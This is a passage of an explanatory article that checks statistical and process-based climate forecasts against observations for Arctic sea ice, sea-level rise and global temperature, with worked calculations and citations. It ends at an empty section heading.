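A change of satellite sensor could bias a repeat of the test that uses published areas. According to the data site *Arctic sea ice*, the 2026 areas may be up to about 0.2 million km² too low compared with earlier years, which would make the regression look better than it is.

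The 20-year trend is a stronger test of the regression than a single summer. People emitted about 350 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide per decade in 2005–2024, so the regression implies a sea ice loss of 1.0 million km² per decade. England and colleagues found a loss of about a third of that in sea ice extent, and their main results were the same for area.

### A mistaken response or a temporary pause

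One explanation is that Diebold and Rudebusch mistook internal variability for a response to emissions. Much of their slope comes from the rapid losses before 2012. England (2025), in the Carbon Brief article *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*, reports that human-caused warming explains up to two thirds of the decline to the 2012 record low, and natural fluctuations the rest. Two thirds of their slope of 2.89 m² per tonne is 1.93 m² per tonne, almost exactly the typical response of the climate models. The match is not fully independent evidence, because researchers rely partly on climate models to separate the human and natural shares.

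The other explanation is that the regression has the response about right and natural fluctuations are temporarily slowing the loss. When they reverse, the ice area would fall back towards the regression line. This remains possible. If the uncertainty in the slope is 0.59 instead of 0.21, as the repeated CMIP6 runs suggest, the 95% interval for the 2026 area widens to about 0.8 to 3.4 million km² and includes the estimate of 3.2 million. But this larger uncertainty also weakens the case that the climate models are wrong, because if internal variability can offset 1 million km² of ice loss since 2005, it could have added a comparable amount of loss before then.

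Most of the evidence favours a response between those of the regression and the typical CMIP6 model. If September area averaged 3.2 million km² in 2020–2026, adding those seven years to the regression would reduce the slope from 2.89 to about 2.4 m² per tonne. That is still about 0.5 above the typical CMIP6 model in the paired comparison, but the gap is less than one standard deviation of the variation between runs. The models may well be too insensitive, but the record to 2026 can now be explained without assuming so.

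The ice's response may also have changed. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, notes that ice in the southern parts of the Arctic now mostly melts by early September. The remaining ice is largely north of 76°N, where the season of strong solar heating is much shorter. If this is a main cause of the slowdown, September ice will be harder to remove than a straight line implies, and its extent may not return to the regression line. England and colleagues found that forced loss slows slightly after 2005 in about half the models and speeds up in the rest.

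Northern forest fires, a driver missing from the scenarios, have increased and could also have slowed the loss. In one climate model, CESM2, adding the fires' recent emissions made September ice recover quickly, but a similar experiment with another model seemingly gave the opposite result. Cleaner shipping fuel, which reduces cooling aerosols, should have sped up the loss since 2020.

The table compares the dates for three responses if emissions stay near 38 billion tonnes a year. The last row combines the observed average area with the median slope of the six paired CMIP6 models.

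| Ice lost per tonne | Predicted area, September 2026 | Cumulative CO₂ at 1 million km² | Year the line gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.89 m² (data to 2019) | 2.1 million km² | 2,287 billion tonnes | 2036 |
| 2.4 m² (with estimated areas to 2026) | 2.6 million km² | about 2,560 billion tonnes | 2044 |
| 1.91 m² (CMIP6 models) | 2.9 million km² | about 2,925 billion tonnes | 2053 |

The first ice-free September would probably come several years before the line reaches the threshold, because the area in a typical year is about 0.4 million km² above or below the line. That equals four years of loss with the strongest response and nearly six with the weakest.

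By 2034, summer sea ice area would be about 1.2 million km² under the strongest response and about 2.4 million km² under the weakest. This gap is nearly three times the usual scatter, so a few more summers of observations should begin to distinguish the two, though a long natural fluctuation could still obscure the difference.

The amount of ice lost per tonne of CO2 also determines whether emissions cuts can prevent an ice-free September. In the CMIP7 "low" scenario, people emit about 670 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, bringing cumulative emissions to roughly 2,470 billion tonnes (ignoring differences in how the figures treat land use). This total is above the threshold for the strongest response in the table and below the thresholds for the other two. With a loss of 2.4 m² per tonne, about 1.2 million km² of September ice would remain in an average year, but some years would still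 fall below 1 million.

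## Sea-level rise: regression on temperature against process models

Global sea level rises because seawater expands as it warms and because glaciers and ice sheets lose ice to the ocean. The usual statistical forecast is a regression on global temperature, rather than on cumulative emissions as for Arctic ice. Future temperature must itself be forecast, so the result depends on an emissions path and on how a climate model responds to it. The main alternative is to model each cause separately and add up the results.

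### One equation for the whole ocean

Ice sheets and the deep ocean take thousands of years to adjust to a warmer climate. Rahmstorf (2007), in *A Semi-Empirical Approach to Projecting Future Sea-Level Rise*, reasoned that for the first few centuries the rate of rise should be roughly proportional to warming above the temperature at which sea level was stable:

dH/dt = a(T − T₀)

H is global sea level, T is global temperature and T₀ is the baseline temperature at which sea level is stable. The model is semi-empirical, so its coefficients come from past data. Rahmstorf used tide-gauge and temperature records for 1880–2001 to estimate a at 3.4 mm per year per °C and T₀ at 0.5 °C below the 1951–1980 average.

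One century can be worked out by hand. In 2000 the temperature was about 0.9 °C above T₀. Suppose it rises steadily by another 2 °C by 2100, roughly as under SSP2-4.5. The average excess over the century is then 1.9 °C, and the rise is

3.4 × 1.9 × 100 = 646 mm, or about 65 cm

An extra degree of warming by 2100 raises the century's average temperature by half a degree, which adds 17 cm to the forecast sea-level rise. The IPCC's 90% range for warming under SSP2-4.5 is 1.4 °C wide, so uncertainty about temperature alone gives this forecast a range about 24 cm wide, before allowing for errors in the equation.

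Vermeer and Rahmstorf (2009), in *Global sea level linked to global temperature*, added a term for the speed of warming:

dH/dt = a(T − T₀) + b dT/dt

Surface water expands as soon as it warms, so one would expect b to be positive. The fit gave −49 mm per °C, together with a larger a of 5.6 and a T₀ of 0.41 °C below the 1951–1980 average. A negative b has much the same effect as a delay, as if sea level responded to the temperature of about nine years earlier (49 ÷ 5.6). For the same century the equation gives

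5.6 × 1.81 × 100 − 49 × 2 ≈ 916 mm, or about 92 cm

The new equation explained 98% of the variance in the historical data, after a correction for water stored in reservoirs. Both equations closely fit nearly the same historical data, but their sea-level projections differ by 27 cm after a century of moderate warming.

The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rahmstorf reported a correlation of 0.88 between temperature and the rate of rise, with a probability of 1.6 in 100 million of arising by chance. He calculated that probability as if his 24 five-year averages were independent, although he had first smoothed the data over 15 years. The record holds only about eight separate 15-year periods, and with eight data points the probability is about 0.4%. Even this calculation does not account for the tendency of any two trending series to correlate. Ventosa-Santaulària, Heres and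 Martínez-Hernández (2014) say in *Long-Memory and the Sea Level-Temperature Relationship* that only a few semi-empirical studies had addressed this problem.

### Adding up the parts

Process-based projections also start from a temperature forecast. For its 2021 report, the IPCC took temperatures from a simple climate model and calculated the ocean's expansion from them. Emulators of larger ice models then gave the losses from glaciers and from Greenland, and two sets of ice-sheet simulations gave a range for Antarctica. A separate calculation, based on population, covered groundwater pumping and dams. Under SSP2-4.5 the contributions by 2100, relative to 1995–2014, are:

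| Component | Median | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 0.20 m | 0.16–0.24 m |
| Glaciers | 0.12 m | 0.10–0.15 m |
| Antarctica | 0.11 m | 0.03–0.29 m |
| Greenland | 0.08 m | 0.04–0.13 m |
| Water stored on land | 0.03 m | 0.02–0.04 m |
| Total | 0.56 m | 0.44–0.76 m |

The upper ends of the five components add up to 0.85 m, but the total's range stops at 0.76 m because all five are unlikely to be that high together. If their errors are independent, the distances from median to upper end combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

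√(0.04² + 0.03² + 0.18² + 0.05² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.19 m

This nearly reproduces the published range. Antarctica's 0.18 m, when squared, makes up about 86% of the sum under the square root, so the upper half of the range mostly reflects uncertainty about the Antarctic ice sheet.

### Why the two methods disagreed

Semi-empirical forecasts were at first much higher than process-based ones. The table shows the gap across three IPCC reports. A1B is a mid-range scenario from the set the IPCC published in 2000. The last semi-empirical entry comes from Kopp and colleagues (2016), who fitted a similar equation to a much longer record.

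| IPCC report | Path and period | Process models | Semi-empirical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A1B, 1990 to 2100 | 0.37 m (0.22–0.50) | 0.85 m (Rahmstorf) |
| 2013 | A1B, 1996 to 2100 (semi-empirical from 1990 or 2000) | 0.60 m (0.42–0.80) | Medians 0.74–1.24 m, ranges between 0.32 and 1.56 m |
| 2013 | RCP4.5, 1986–2005 to 2081–2100 | 0.47 m (0.32–0.63) | Medians 0.56–0.97 m, ranges between 0.43 and 1.24 m |
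| 2021 | SSP5-8.5 or RCP8.5, to 2100 | 0.77 m (0.63–1.01) | 0.52–1.31 m (Kopp and colleagues) |

The semi-empirical ranges and the 2007 process range run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The other process ranges are "likely" ranges, which cover less of the probability.

In 2007 the process models left out any rapid future acceleration in the ice sheets' flow into the sea, because nobody could model it with confidence. The known contributions also explained only about 60% of the rise observed in 1961–2003, so a method fitted to the total rise seemed a sensible alternative. By 2013 modellers could account for the past rise much better and had added an estimate for ice flow, which raised their projections.

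The IPCC's 2013 report nevertheless gave semi-empirical projections "low confidence" and process-model projections "medium confidence". Its chapter *Sea Level Change* describes how sensitive the semi-empirical results were to the choice of data. Two versions of one sea-level reconstruction differed by less than one standard deviation at all times, but fitting the same model to each gave projections for 2100 about 20 cm apart.

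The chapter also gives reasons why the fitted relationship may not last. As with sea ice, the forecast extends a line well beyond the conditions used to fit it. Heat enters the ocean less efficiently as warming penetrates deeper, and glaciers contribute less as they shrink, although some colder glaciers will start to melt. Rahmstorf had tested the first effect by fitting his equation to a climate model's simulated sea level up to 2000 and then using it to predict the model's later sea level. The equation gave 51 cm of thermal expansion by 2100, compared with 39 cm in the climate model.

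Some researchers defended the high semi-empirical figures by suggesting that these figures included future ice-sheet losses that the process models missed. The IPCC rejected this because changes in ice flow contributed little to the twentieth-century rise used to fit the semi-empirical models.

Kopp and colleagues attacked the data problem by combining tide gauges with geological evidence of sea level over nearly 3,000 years. *Economic damages from Hurricane Sandy attributable to sea level rise*, a later application of their model, gives its equation as

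dh/dt = a(T − T₀(t)) + c(t)

The baseline T₀ now changes over time, and the small term c allows for a continuing response to climate changes long before industrialisation. Temperature and sea level both mostly rose from 1880 onwards, so a fit to data from that period alone can hardly distinguish a strong response to recent warming from a rise already under way.

Evidence from earlier centuries helps to distinguish between them. Kopp and colleagues estimate that sea level fell by about 0.2 mm a year between 1000 and 1400, while the world cooled by about 0.2 °C. If sea level was in balance with temperature at the start, Rahmstorf's equation would give a fall of 0.7 mm a year once that cooling was complete, and Vermeer and Rahmstorf's would give 1.1 mm. The comparison is rough, because the cooling was gradual and the uncertainty in the reconstructed rate is about as large as the rate itself,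 but it favours a weaker long-term response than either equation gives.

With the longer record, the 90% range for RCP8.5 became 0.52–1.31 m, compared with the IPCC's 2013 likely range of 0.52–0.98 m. For RCP2.6, the corresponding ranges were 0.24–0.61 m and 0.28–0.61 m, so hardly any disagreement remained for this low-emissions path.

The process models have also changed since then. *The Transient Sea Level Response to External Forcing in CMIP6 Models* compares estimates of how much the rate of sea-level rise increases per degree of warming. The 2013 projections imply 2.7 mm per year per degree and the 2021 projections 3.4, the same as Rahmstorf's coefficient. Observations give 3.3 ± 0.4. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the baseline temperature, T₀. The hand calculation for SSP2-4.5 came out 9 cm above the IPCC's median, and raising T₀ by about a quarter of a degree would remove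 the difference.

### What tide gauges and satellites have measured

Satellites have measured global sea level since the early 1990s, long enough to test some old projections. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) tested those in the IPCC's second report, published in 1996. The report projected a most likely rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the observed rise was 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. Extending the average rate for 1901–1990, as the IPCC now estimates it, would have given only 4 cm.

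The components were less accurate than the total. The 1996 projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, because scientists knew little about how warm seawater could destabilise Antarctic ice and did not foresee how fast Greenland's ice would flow into the ocean. The total was only about 1 cm too low, so the other components together must have been about 1 cm too high, which cancelled roughly half of the ice-sheet error.

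The exact amount is hard to establish because the measured components don't quite add up to the measured total. For 1993–2018, the IPCC's components sum to 7.2 cm, while satellites show 8.1 cm. If the component measurements are right, the 1996 projection overestimated everything except the ice sheets by closer to 2 cm, and most of the error cancelled.

The projection was still useful because it correctly anticipated a much faster rise than in the previous century. But the accurate total is poor evidence that the same models would have been right for 2100. Ice-sheet losses added an average of 0.7 mm a year over 1993–2018 and 1.4 mm a year over 2006–2018. An overestimate of expansion or glacier melt will not keep offsetting an error that grows this quickly.

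Uncertainty about emissions has little effect on a comparison of projected and observed sea level over two or three decades. In the 2013 report, the median projections for all four RCPs stay within 5 cm of one another until mid-century, because sea level responds to accumulated warming. Such a comparison therefore mainly tests the modelled response of sea level, even if the models are not rerun with the drivers that actually occurred.

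The 2013 projections have also done well so far. Their central rate for 2007–2013 was about 3.7 mm a year. This looked slightly high at the time, since the observed rate for 1993–2010 was 3.2 mm a year, but the observed rate for 2006–2018 was 3.7 mm. The IPCC also cites a comparison with tide gauges that found the projections consistent with observed trends up to 2018.

Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, checked the same report's regional projections against satellite data for 2007–2022. After they filtered out most of the internal variability, the observations lay inside the 90% intervals over 96% of the ocean's area. This suggests that the intervals were, if anything, a little too wide. However, sea levels in neighbouring areas rise and fall together, so the comparison provides far fewer independent tests than the area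 implies. The projections tended to overestimate the part of the rise caused by added water, whereas the 1996 report underestimated the contribution from ice sheets.

No comparable study of the semi-empirical forecasts made in 2007 and 2009 seems to exist. The published tests mostly use older data. In *Response to Comments on “A Semi-Empirical Approach to Projecting Future Sea-Level Rise”* (2007), Rahmstorf fitted his equation to data from 1880–1940 and predicted the rise to 2000 within 2 cm. Another team fitted a semi-empirical model to data up to 1960 and predicted the rise over 1961–2003. The prediction was accurate with one sea-level reconstruction and 75% too high with another, although the two reconstructions show similar rises over the predicted years.

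Observed temperatures allow a rough test of the two published equations. In NASA's record, 2006–2018 was about 0.74 °C warmer than 1951–1980, and the world was warming by about 0.02 °C a year.

| Rate of rise, 2006–2018 | Calculation | mm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rahmstorf | 3.4 × 1.24 | 4.2 |
| Vermeer and Rahmstorf | 5.6 × 1.15 − 49 × 0.02 | 5.5 |
| Observed, with 90% range | | 3.7 (3.2–4.2) |

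Rahmstorf's equation overestimated the rise by about 14%, which put it at the edge of the observed range. The 2009 equation fitted the past better but overestimated the rise by about 50%. Changes in water stored on land do not explain this error. They added about 0.6 mm a year to sea level in this period, so subtracting them from the observed rise would widen the gap. On this evidence the IPCC was right to distrust the highest semi-empirical forecasts, though its own 2013 projections assumed a weaker response per degree than observations now suggest.

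### Ice losses with no precedent in the record

Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by many metres, but it supplied only about 4% of the measured contributions to sea-level rise between 1901 and 2018, so a single coefficient fitted to that period contains almost no information about a collapse there. The 1.31 m at the top of Kopp and colleagues' range comes from high warming and a strong fitted response, not from an estimate of how likely a collapse is.

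Some newer semi-empirical models divide the rise into components to deal with this. *Relative sea level projections constrained by historical trends at tide gauge sites* (Perrette and Mengel, 2025) includes a temperature-squared term for each ice sheet, so that losses can grow faster than warming. *Sea-level projections representing the deeply uncertain contribution* (Bakker and colleagues, 2017) fits separate models for thermal expansion, glaciers and each ice sheet, and treats West Antarctica as deeply uncertain. Both approaches allow for larger losses, but the past century offers little evidence for estimating their size.

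Process modellers can represent a collapse directly if they know the mechanism. In 2013 the IPCC judged that only a collapse of the parts of Antarctica's ice resting on ground below sea level could push sea-level rise well above the likely range this century, and by no more than several tenths of a metre. It gave no probability for this. Clark and colleagues (2015) still thought that rises outside the likely range could not be estimated reliably, and they had low confidence in estimates based on expert opinion.

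The 2021 report kept such processes out of its likely range but also published a second, "low confidence" range. This range drew on a formal survey of ice-sheet experts and a model of marine ice cliff instability, in which floating ice shelves break up and expose cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, exposing further cliffs behind them. Because the IPCC could not tell which source was more accurate, it used them as bounds instead of averaging them into one distribution.

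For SSP5-8.5, the resulting range for 2100 is 0.63–1.61 m, and its 95th percentile is 2.3 m. Under SSP1-2.6 the extra processes have little influence before 2100. The central two thirds of each distribution for SSP5-8.5 are:

| Treatment of the ice sheets | Median in 2100 | Range in 2100 | Range in 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes with at least medium confidence | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.01 m | 1.02–1.89 m |
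| Expert survey | 1.01 m | 0.70–1.61 m | 1.23–2.93 m |
| Ice cliff instability | 0.99 m | 0.82–1.19 m | 2.58–4.83 m |

The chance of passing a high threshold depends almost entirely on which row is used. The expert survey gives a 17% chance that the sea will rise more than 1.61 m by 2100. The other two distributions give chances well below 1%, if the upper half of each is roughly normal. Fixing the emissions path and the temperature does not remove this difference, so an engineer building a dyke would also have to weight rival accounts of how ice breaks. For example, giving the expert survey a weight of one fifth would make the chance a little over 3%.

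The ice cliff model gives by far the highest projection of the three for 2150, although its median for 2100 is slightly below the expert survey's. The IPCC expects sea level to rise by more than 1 m eventually under any scenario with further warming, so it treats timing as the main question about a very large rise. Under SSP5-8.5, the processes the IPCC can model with at least medium confidence raise sea level past 1 m between about 2100 and 2150. If low-confidence processes are included, that could happen by about 2080.

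## Global temperature forecasts made before 2010 and what happened

Modellers have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and these can now be checked against up to half a century of observations. The early projections were single lines without probabilities. Later forecasters added ranges, and some replaced the climate model with a regression. All of them had to make assumptions about the drivers, so errors can come from those assumptions or from the estimated temperature response to the drivers.

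### Two tests for 17 projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for projections that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide concentrations. They found 14 in eleven papers published between 1970 and 1993, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared each projection with observations from its publication until 2017 or its final year, whichever came first. They left an eighteenth projection, from the IPCC's 2007 report, out of the main count because it had only ten years of observations to compare with.

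Their first test compares the rate of warming over time. To allow for wrong assumptions about the drivers, the second compares warming per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues regressed temperature on human-caused forcing and scaled the slope to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂, set at 3.7 watts per square metre, and ΔT ÷ ΔF is the slope of temperature against forcing. TCR is the transient climate response, estimated here from whatever path the forcing took instead of from the standard experiment. This estimate is a substitute for rerunning the old model with the drivers that actually occurred.

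"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of past forcing to represent what actually happened. A projection passed a test if the 95% interval for the difference between model and observations included zero.

| | Warming per year | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 | 14 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
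| Too little warming | 3 | 1 |
| Average skill score | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than assuming no change. For a single trend, the score is roughly 1 minus the fractional error, so 0.69 corresponds to an error of about 31%.

Allowing for the forcing increased the number of passes but did not change the average skill. Eight projections scored better on the second test, eight scored worse and one stayed the same. Some of the extra passes occurred because the test was looser, since uncertainty about past forcing widens the range within which a projection passes. For the three models from 1970, the average width of the uncertainty range around the skill score grew from 0.41 to 1.04. The 14 passes out of 17 are evidence that most of the old models are compatible with the observations, but not that correcting the forcing made them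 more accurate overall.

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed warming over time but not the warming per unit of forcing. Its response to forcing was too strong and its forcing was too weak, and the errors cancelled. Several other models from the 1970s had the same two errors. Their response was too strong because they assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly and left out the heat that the deep ocean absorbs. Their forcing was too weak because they included only carbon dioxide.

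A 1971 model by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider projected too little warming and failed both tests. Schneider found faults in how it treated radiation in 1975, and his 1981 model with Starley Thompson did much better. John Sawyer's 1972 projection scored 0.83 on both tests. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, calls that accuracy "somewhat fortuitous" in RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019).

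The models from the 1970s are still the most impressive of the set. Scientists then thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so extending the recent trend would have predicted the wrong direction. By the 1990s, a straight line through the previous 20 years would have been a good forecast, and a forecast of no change was easy to beat.

### Hansen's Scenario B

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that greenhouse warming had begun. He presented projections for three scenarios from one of the first three-dimensional models used to project future climate. Scenario A assumed high emissions, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. Hansen and his co-authors described Scenario B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

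Between 1988 and 2017, Scenario B warmed about 54% more than the world did. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the central estimate of the realised forcing. Warming is the forcing multiplied by the response to it, so the two errors multiply:

1.54 = 1.27 × 1.21

Scenario B's temperature response to forcing was about 21% too strong. In round numbers, suppose that each decade the world warmed by 0.18 °C and forcing grew by 0.40 watts per square metre. The implied transient climate response (TCR) is 3.7 × 0.18 ÷ 0.40, or 1.7 °C. Scenario B would then have warming of 0.28 °C and forcing growth of 0.51 watts per square metre each decade, which implies a TCR of 2.0 °C.

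Hausfather and colleagues attribute the overestimates in Scenarios A and B and the IPCC's 1990 report largely to the forcing. For Scenario B, the forcing accounts for only a little over half of the error (on a logarithmic scale). The remaining response error of 21% is small enough to pass the second test, given the uncertainty in the observations. Part of it arises because the model's figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the observed records use water temperatures over the ocean, which rise more slowly. Using water temperatures over the ocean for the model too would lower its trend by about 7% and its response error to about 13%.

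Most of the excess forcing came from methane and from halocarbons, which include the CFCs that governments had just agreed to restrict. Carbon dioxide in Scenario B was slightly too low, according to *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), a critique on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog. An older analysis by the website Skeptical Science put the forcing error at 5–10%, over a shorter period in which the warming error was also smaller. It also found the model roughly 25% too sensitive. The model eventually warmed by 4.2 °C when carbon dioxide doubled, 40% above the IPCC's present best estimate. Much of that difference does not appear within a few decades, because the ocean is still absorbing heat.

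Hansen's other scenarios show a weakness in the second test. The same model produced all three scenarios, so the response error should be the same in each. The figures for A and C in this table are estimates from the published skill scores and, for A, the published forcing error.

| Scenario | Warming, as a multiple of observed | Forcing, as a multiple of realised | Implied response, as a multiple of observed |
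|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.62 | 1.97 | 0.82 |
| B | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| C | 0.66 | about 0.4 | 1.72 |

The response looks too weak in Scenario A and far too strong in Scenario C because temperature lags behind forcing. When forcing rises very fast, as in Scenario A, much of the resulting warming has not yet happened. In Scenario C, forcing is roughly constant after 2000, but the model keeps warming in response to earlier increases. The method works when projected forcing grew at about the same rate as actual forcing. Most of the 17 projections were within a factor of 1.3 of the actual rate, and Scenario B is only just inside that limit.

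Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, judged that Hansen's projections had "stood up remarkably well". A critique on Curry's blog pointed out that Scenario C had the trend closest to observations, even though it assumed that carbon dioxide would stop rising at 368 parts per million in 2000, and the actual concentration reached 407 in 2017. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives an observed trend since 1984 of 0.23 °C per decade, compared with 0.35 for Scenario A, 0.29 for B and 0.15 for C. Scenario B has since become the closest, with a trend 26% above the observed one.

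If Scenario B's forcing is still about 27% too high, the error in the response has fallen from 21% to almost nothing within eight years. Part of the change comes from the different starting year, and much of the rest from the recent heat. Such a large change in so short a time suggests that the response error was never known very precisely.

### A forecast with a stated range

Allen, Stott and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the uncertainty in forecasts of anthropogenic climate change*, used past observations to correct a model and to put a range around its forecast. Their main example was HadCM2, a model from the UK's Met Office, and they proceeded in four steps:

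1. They ran the model with greenhouse gases alone, and again with greenhouse gases and sulphate aerosols.
2. From these runs they worked out how the temperature pattern caused by each driver develops over space and time.
3. They found the multiples of the two patterns that best reproduce the observed temperatures of 1946–1996. Internal variability in long runs with constant drivers determined how uncertain these multiples were.
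4. They applied the same multiples to the model's future warming under IS92a, a "business as usual" emissions scenario.

Between the decade 1986–1996 and the decade 2036–2046, the uncorrected model had 1.35 °C of greenhouse warming and 0.35 °C of sulphate cooling, or 1.0 °C of net warming. The best multiple for sulphates was 0.6. The published central forecast of 0.9 °C implies a multiple of about 0.82 for greenhouse gases:

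0.82 × 1.35 − 0.6 × 0.35 ≈ 0.9 °C

The 90% range was 0.55 to 1.2 °C. It is fairly narrow even though neither multiple is well known, because the different combinations of warming and cooling that fit the past lead to similar futures under IS92a. This no longer holds if sulphate cooling stops growing. Allen and colleagues calculated that the central forecast would then be 0.2 °C higher and the top of the range would be 1.7 °C.

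Their method does not require knowing the climate sensitivity. In a simple climate model, they found that warming by the 2040s was nearly proportional to the human-caused warming of the twentieth century, whatever the sensitivity and however fast the ocean absorbed heat. If past warming was 0.25 to 0.5 °C per century, warming by the 2040s would be 1 to 2 °C. The same past warming would be consistent with a sensitivity of 1.5 to 4 °C if the ocean absorbs heat quickly, but would set no useful upper limit on sensitivity if it absorbs heat slowly. An accurate forecast for 50 years ahead is therefore weak evidence about the eventual warming.

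*Test of a decadal climate forecast* (2013), by Allen, John Mitchell and Peter Stott, compared the forecast with observations. The forecast predicted that the decade to December 2012 would be 0.25 °C warmer than the decade to August 1996, and the observations agreed to within a few hundredths of a degree, as Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?* (2013) reported. The forecast also gave the outcome a higher probability density than either the CMIP5 ensemble or a random walk with no tendency to warm did.

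The climate scientist James Annan gave the 2000 forecast less credit. In *Decadal prediction stuff part 2* (2013), he read the observed warming off the published graph as 0.27 °C and the CMIP5 average as 0.41 °C. He argued that the forecast's range was so wide that the observed warming was almost certain to fall inside it, and that its landing at the centre was luck. If the world had warmed by 0.4 °C, the outcome would still have been well inside the range, but the CMIP5 average would have been closer to it than the centre of the 2000 forecast. He also noted that the forecasters used data only up to 1996 but published in 2000, after seeing several more years of warming.

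Data to 2025 support his refusal to rank the methods on one decade of results. At the observed rate of 0.23 °C per decade, 2016–2025 was about 0.68 °C warmer than the decade to 1996. The value below for the 2000 forecast is linearly interpolated between its values for 2002–2012 and 2036–2046, with the range scaled in proportion. The CMIP5 value extends the 2012 value at 0.22 °C per decade.

| Warming since the decade to August 1996 | Allen and colleagues | CMIP5 average | Observed |
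|---|---|---|---|
| Decade to December 2012 | 0.25 °C | 0.41 °C | 0.27 °C |
| 2016–2025 | about 0.50 °C (0.31–0.67) | about 0.70 °C | about 0.68 °C |

The ensemble that performed worse in the 2013 comparison is now much closer to the observations, which have moved from the centre of the 2000 forecast's range to its top edge. The observations are not clearly outside that range, because it covers only the human-caused trend and would be wider if it included internal variability.

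The forecast could have been too low even if the corrected response was strong enough, because IS92a was wrong about both main drivers. The model runs represented its greenhouse gases by a 1% annual rise in carbon dioxide, which Annan called very large, and he called its increase in aerosols huge compared with more modern scenarios. Real sulphur emissions have fallen since the mid-2000s. Slower growth in greenhouse gases would lower the forecast, and less aerosol cooling would raise it. Nobody seems to have rerun the calculation with the actual drivers, so the size of the remaining error is unknown.

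### Lean and Rind's regression

Lean and Rind (2009), in *How will Earth’s surface temperature change in future decades?*, forecast temperature without a climate model. They fitted monthly global temperatures for 1980–2008 to four series:

T(t) = c₀ + c_E E(t − 4) + c_V V(t − 7) + c_S S(t − 1) + c_A A(t − 120)

E is an index of El Niño, V is volcanic aerosol, S is the sun's output and A is human influence. The numbers are delays in months, which Lean and Rind chose to give the best fit. El Niño is internal variability, not a driver, but the regression treats it as an input, so the forecaster also has to supply its future path. The four series explained 76% of the variance. As a test, Lean and Rind fitted the model to 1970–1999 and got an average of 0.53 °C for 2001–2005, relative to 1951–1980. The observed value was 0.56 °C.

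For the forecast, they extended the linear trend in human influence and assumed the sun would repeat its previous 11-year cycle. They left eruptions and El Niño out of the main forecast because nobody can predict either a decade ahead. In a separate scenario, they added a Pinatubo-like eruption in 2014 and a very strong El Niño in 2019, which together produced a rise of 0.4 °C between those years.

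The observed values in this table are from NASA's temperature record. Levels are relative to 1951–1980.

| | Main forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Change from 2009 to 2014 | +0.15 ± 0.03 °C | about +0.09 °C |
| Level in 2014 | 0.7 °C | about 0.75 °C |
| Change from 2014 to 2019 | +0.03 ± 0.01 °C | about +0.23 °C |
| Level in 2019 | about 0.73 °C | about 0.98 °C |

A year before its first target date, Lean and Rind's forecast looked slightly too warm. In *Global Temperature Update Through 2013*, Hansen, Sato and Ruedy (2014) put 2013 at 0.6 °C. They thought cooling in the tropical Pacific had probably slowed the warming more than slower growth in forcing had. The forecast for 2014 turned out close to the observed temperature, but the next five years warmed more than Lean and Rind expected, as they had forecast almost no warming for that period.

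The sun explains only a small part of this error. Lean and Rind's average warming rate was 0.17 °C per decade, or 0.085 °C in five years, so their forecast for 2014–2019 must include about 0.055 °C of solar cooling. The actual solar cooling was smaller because the solar cycle was weaker than the earlier one they used in the forecast. Even with no solar cooling, they would have forecast only 0.085 °C of warming.

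The assumed human contribution was probably too small. *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 Skeptical Science article by Zeke Hausfather, cites an estimate of about 0.27 °C per decade for current human-caused warming. Using that rate and halving the solar decline raises the forecast to about 0.11 °C, and a weak El Niño in 2019 adds a few hundredths of a degree. That leaves roughly 0.1 °C unexplained, an ordinary difference between two single years.

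Several choices could have made the human contribution too small. Lean and Rind used a temperature record that covered about 80% of the globe and had large gaps in the fast-warming Arctic. They assumed that human forcing would keep growing steadily, but falling aerosol emissions have since added to it. The ten-year delay in their equation was also a problem. A fall in aerosols has no effect in it for a decade, so entering the realised aerosols for 2009–2019 would not have corrected the forecast for 2019. In an energy-balance model like Stat-RCM, the surface makes most of its first adjustment within a few years.

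The stated margins were also far too narrow. The forecast missed by 20 times its published margin of 0.01 °C. The margins reflect only how much the forecast changed when Lean and Rind fitted the model to different periods, not internal variability. If annual temperatures vary randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of about 0.09 °C, as in Stat-RCM, the difference between two years has a standard deviation of 0.13 °C. Including this variability would have given a 90% range of 0.03 ± 0.21 °C, which just includes the outcome.

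Their longer forecast was that warming would average 0.17 ± 0.03 °C per decade for two decades. At that rate, the temperature would rise from 0.55 °C in 2009 to about 0.9 °C around 2030. NASA's average for 2016–2025 is already about 1.0 °C, so the world would have to cool for this forecast to come true.

Statistical forecasts could still be useful for a decade ahead. Suckling and Smith (2013) compared decadal probability forecasts from a European set of climate models with those from several simple empirical models, and one of the empirical models often did better. Lean and Rind's regression failed over one five-year period, and both its assumed human-caused trend and its treatment of noise affected that result.

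### How much agreement proves

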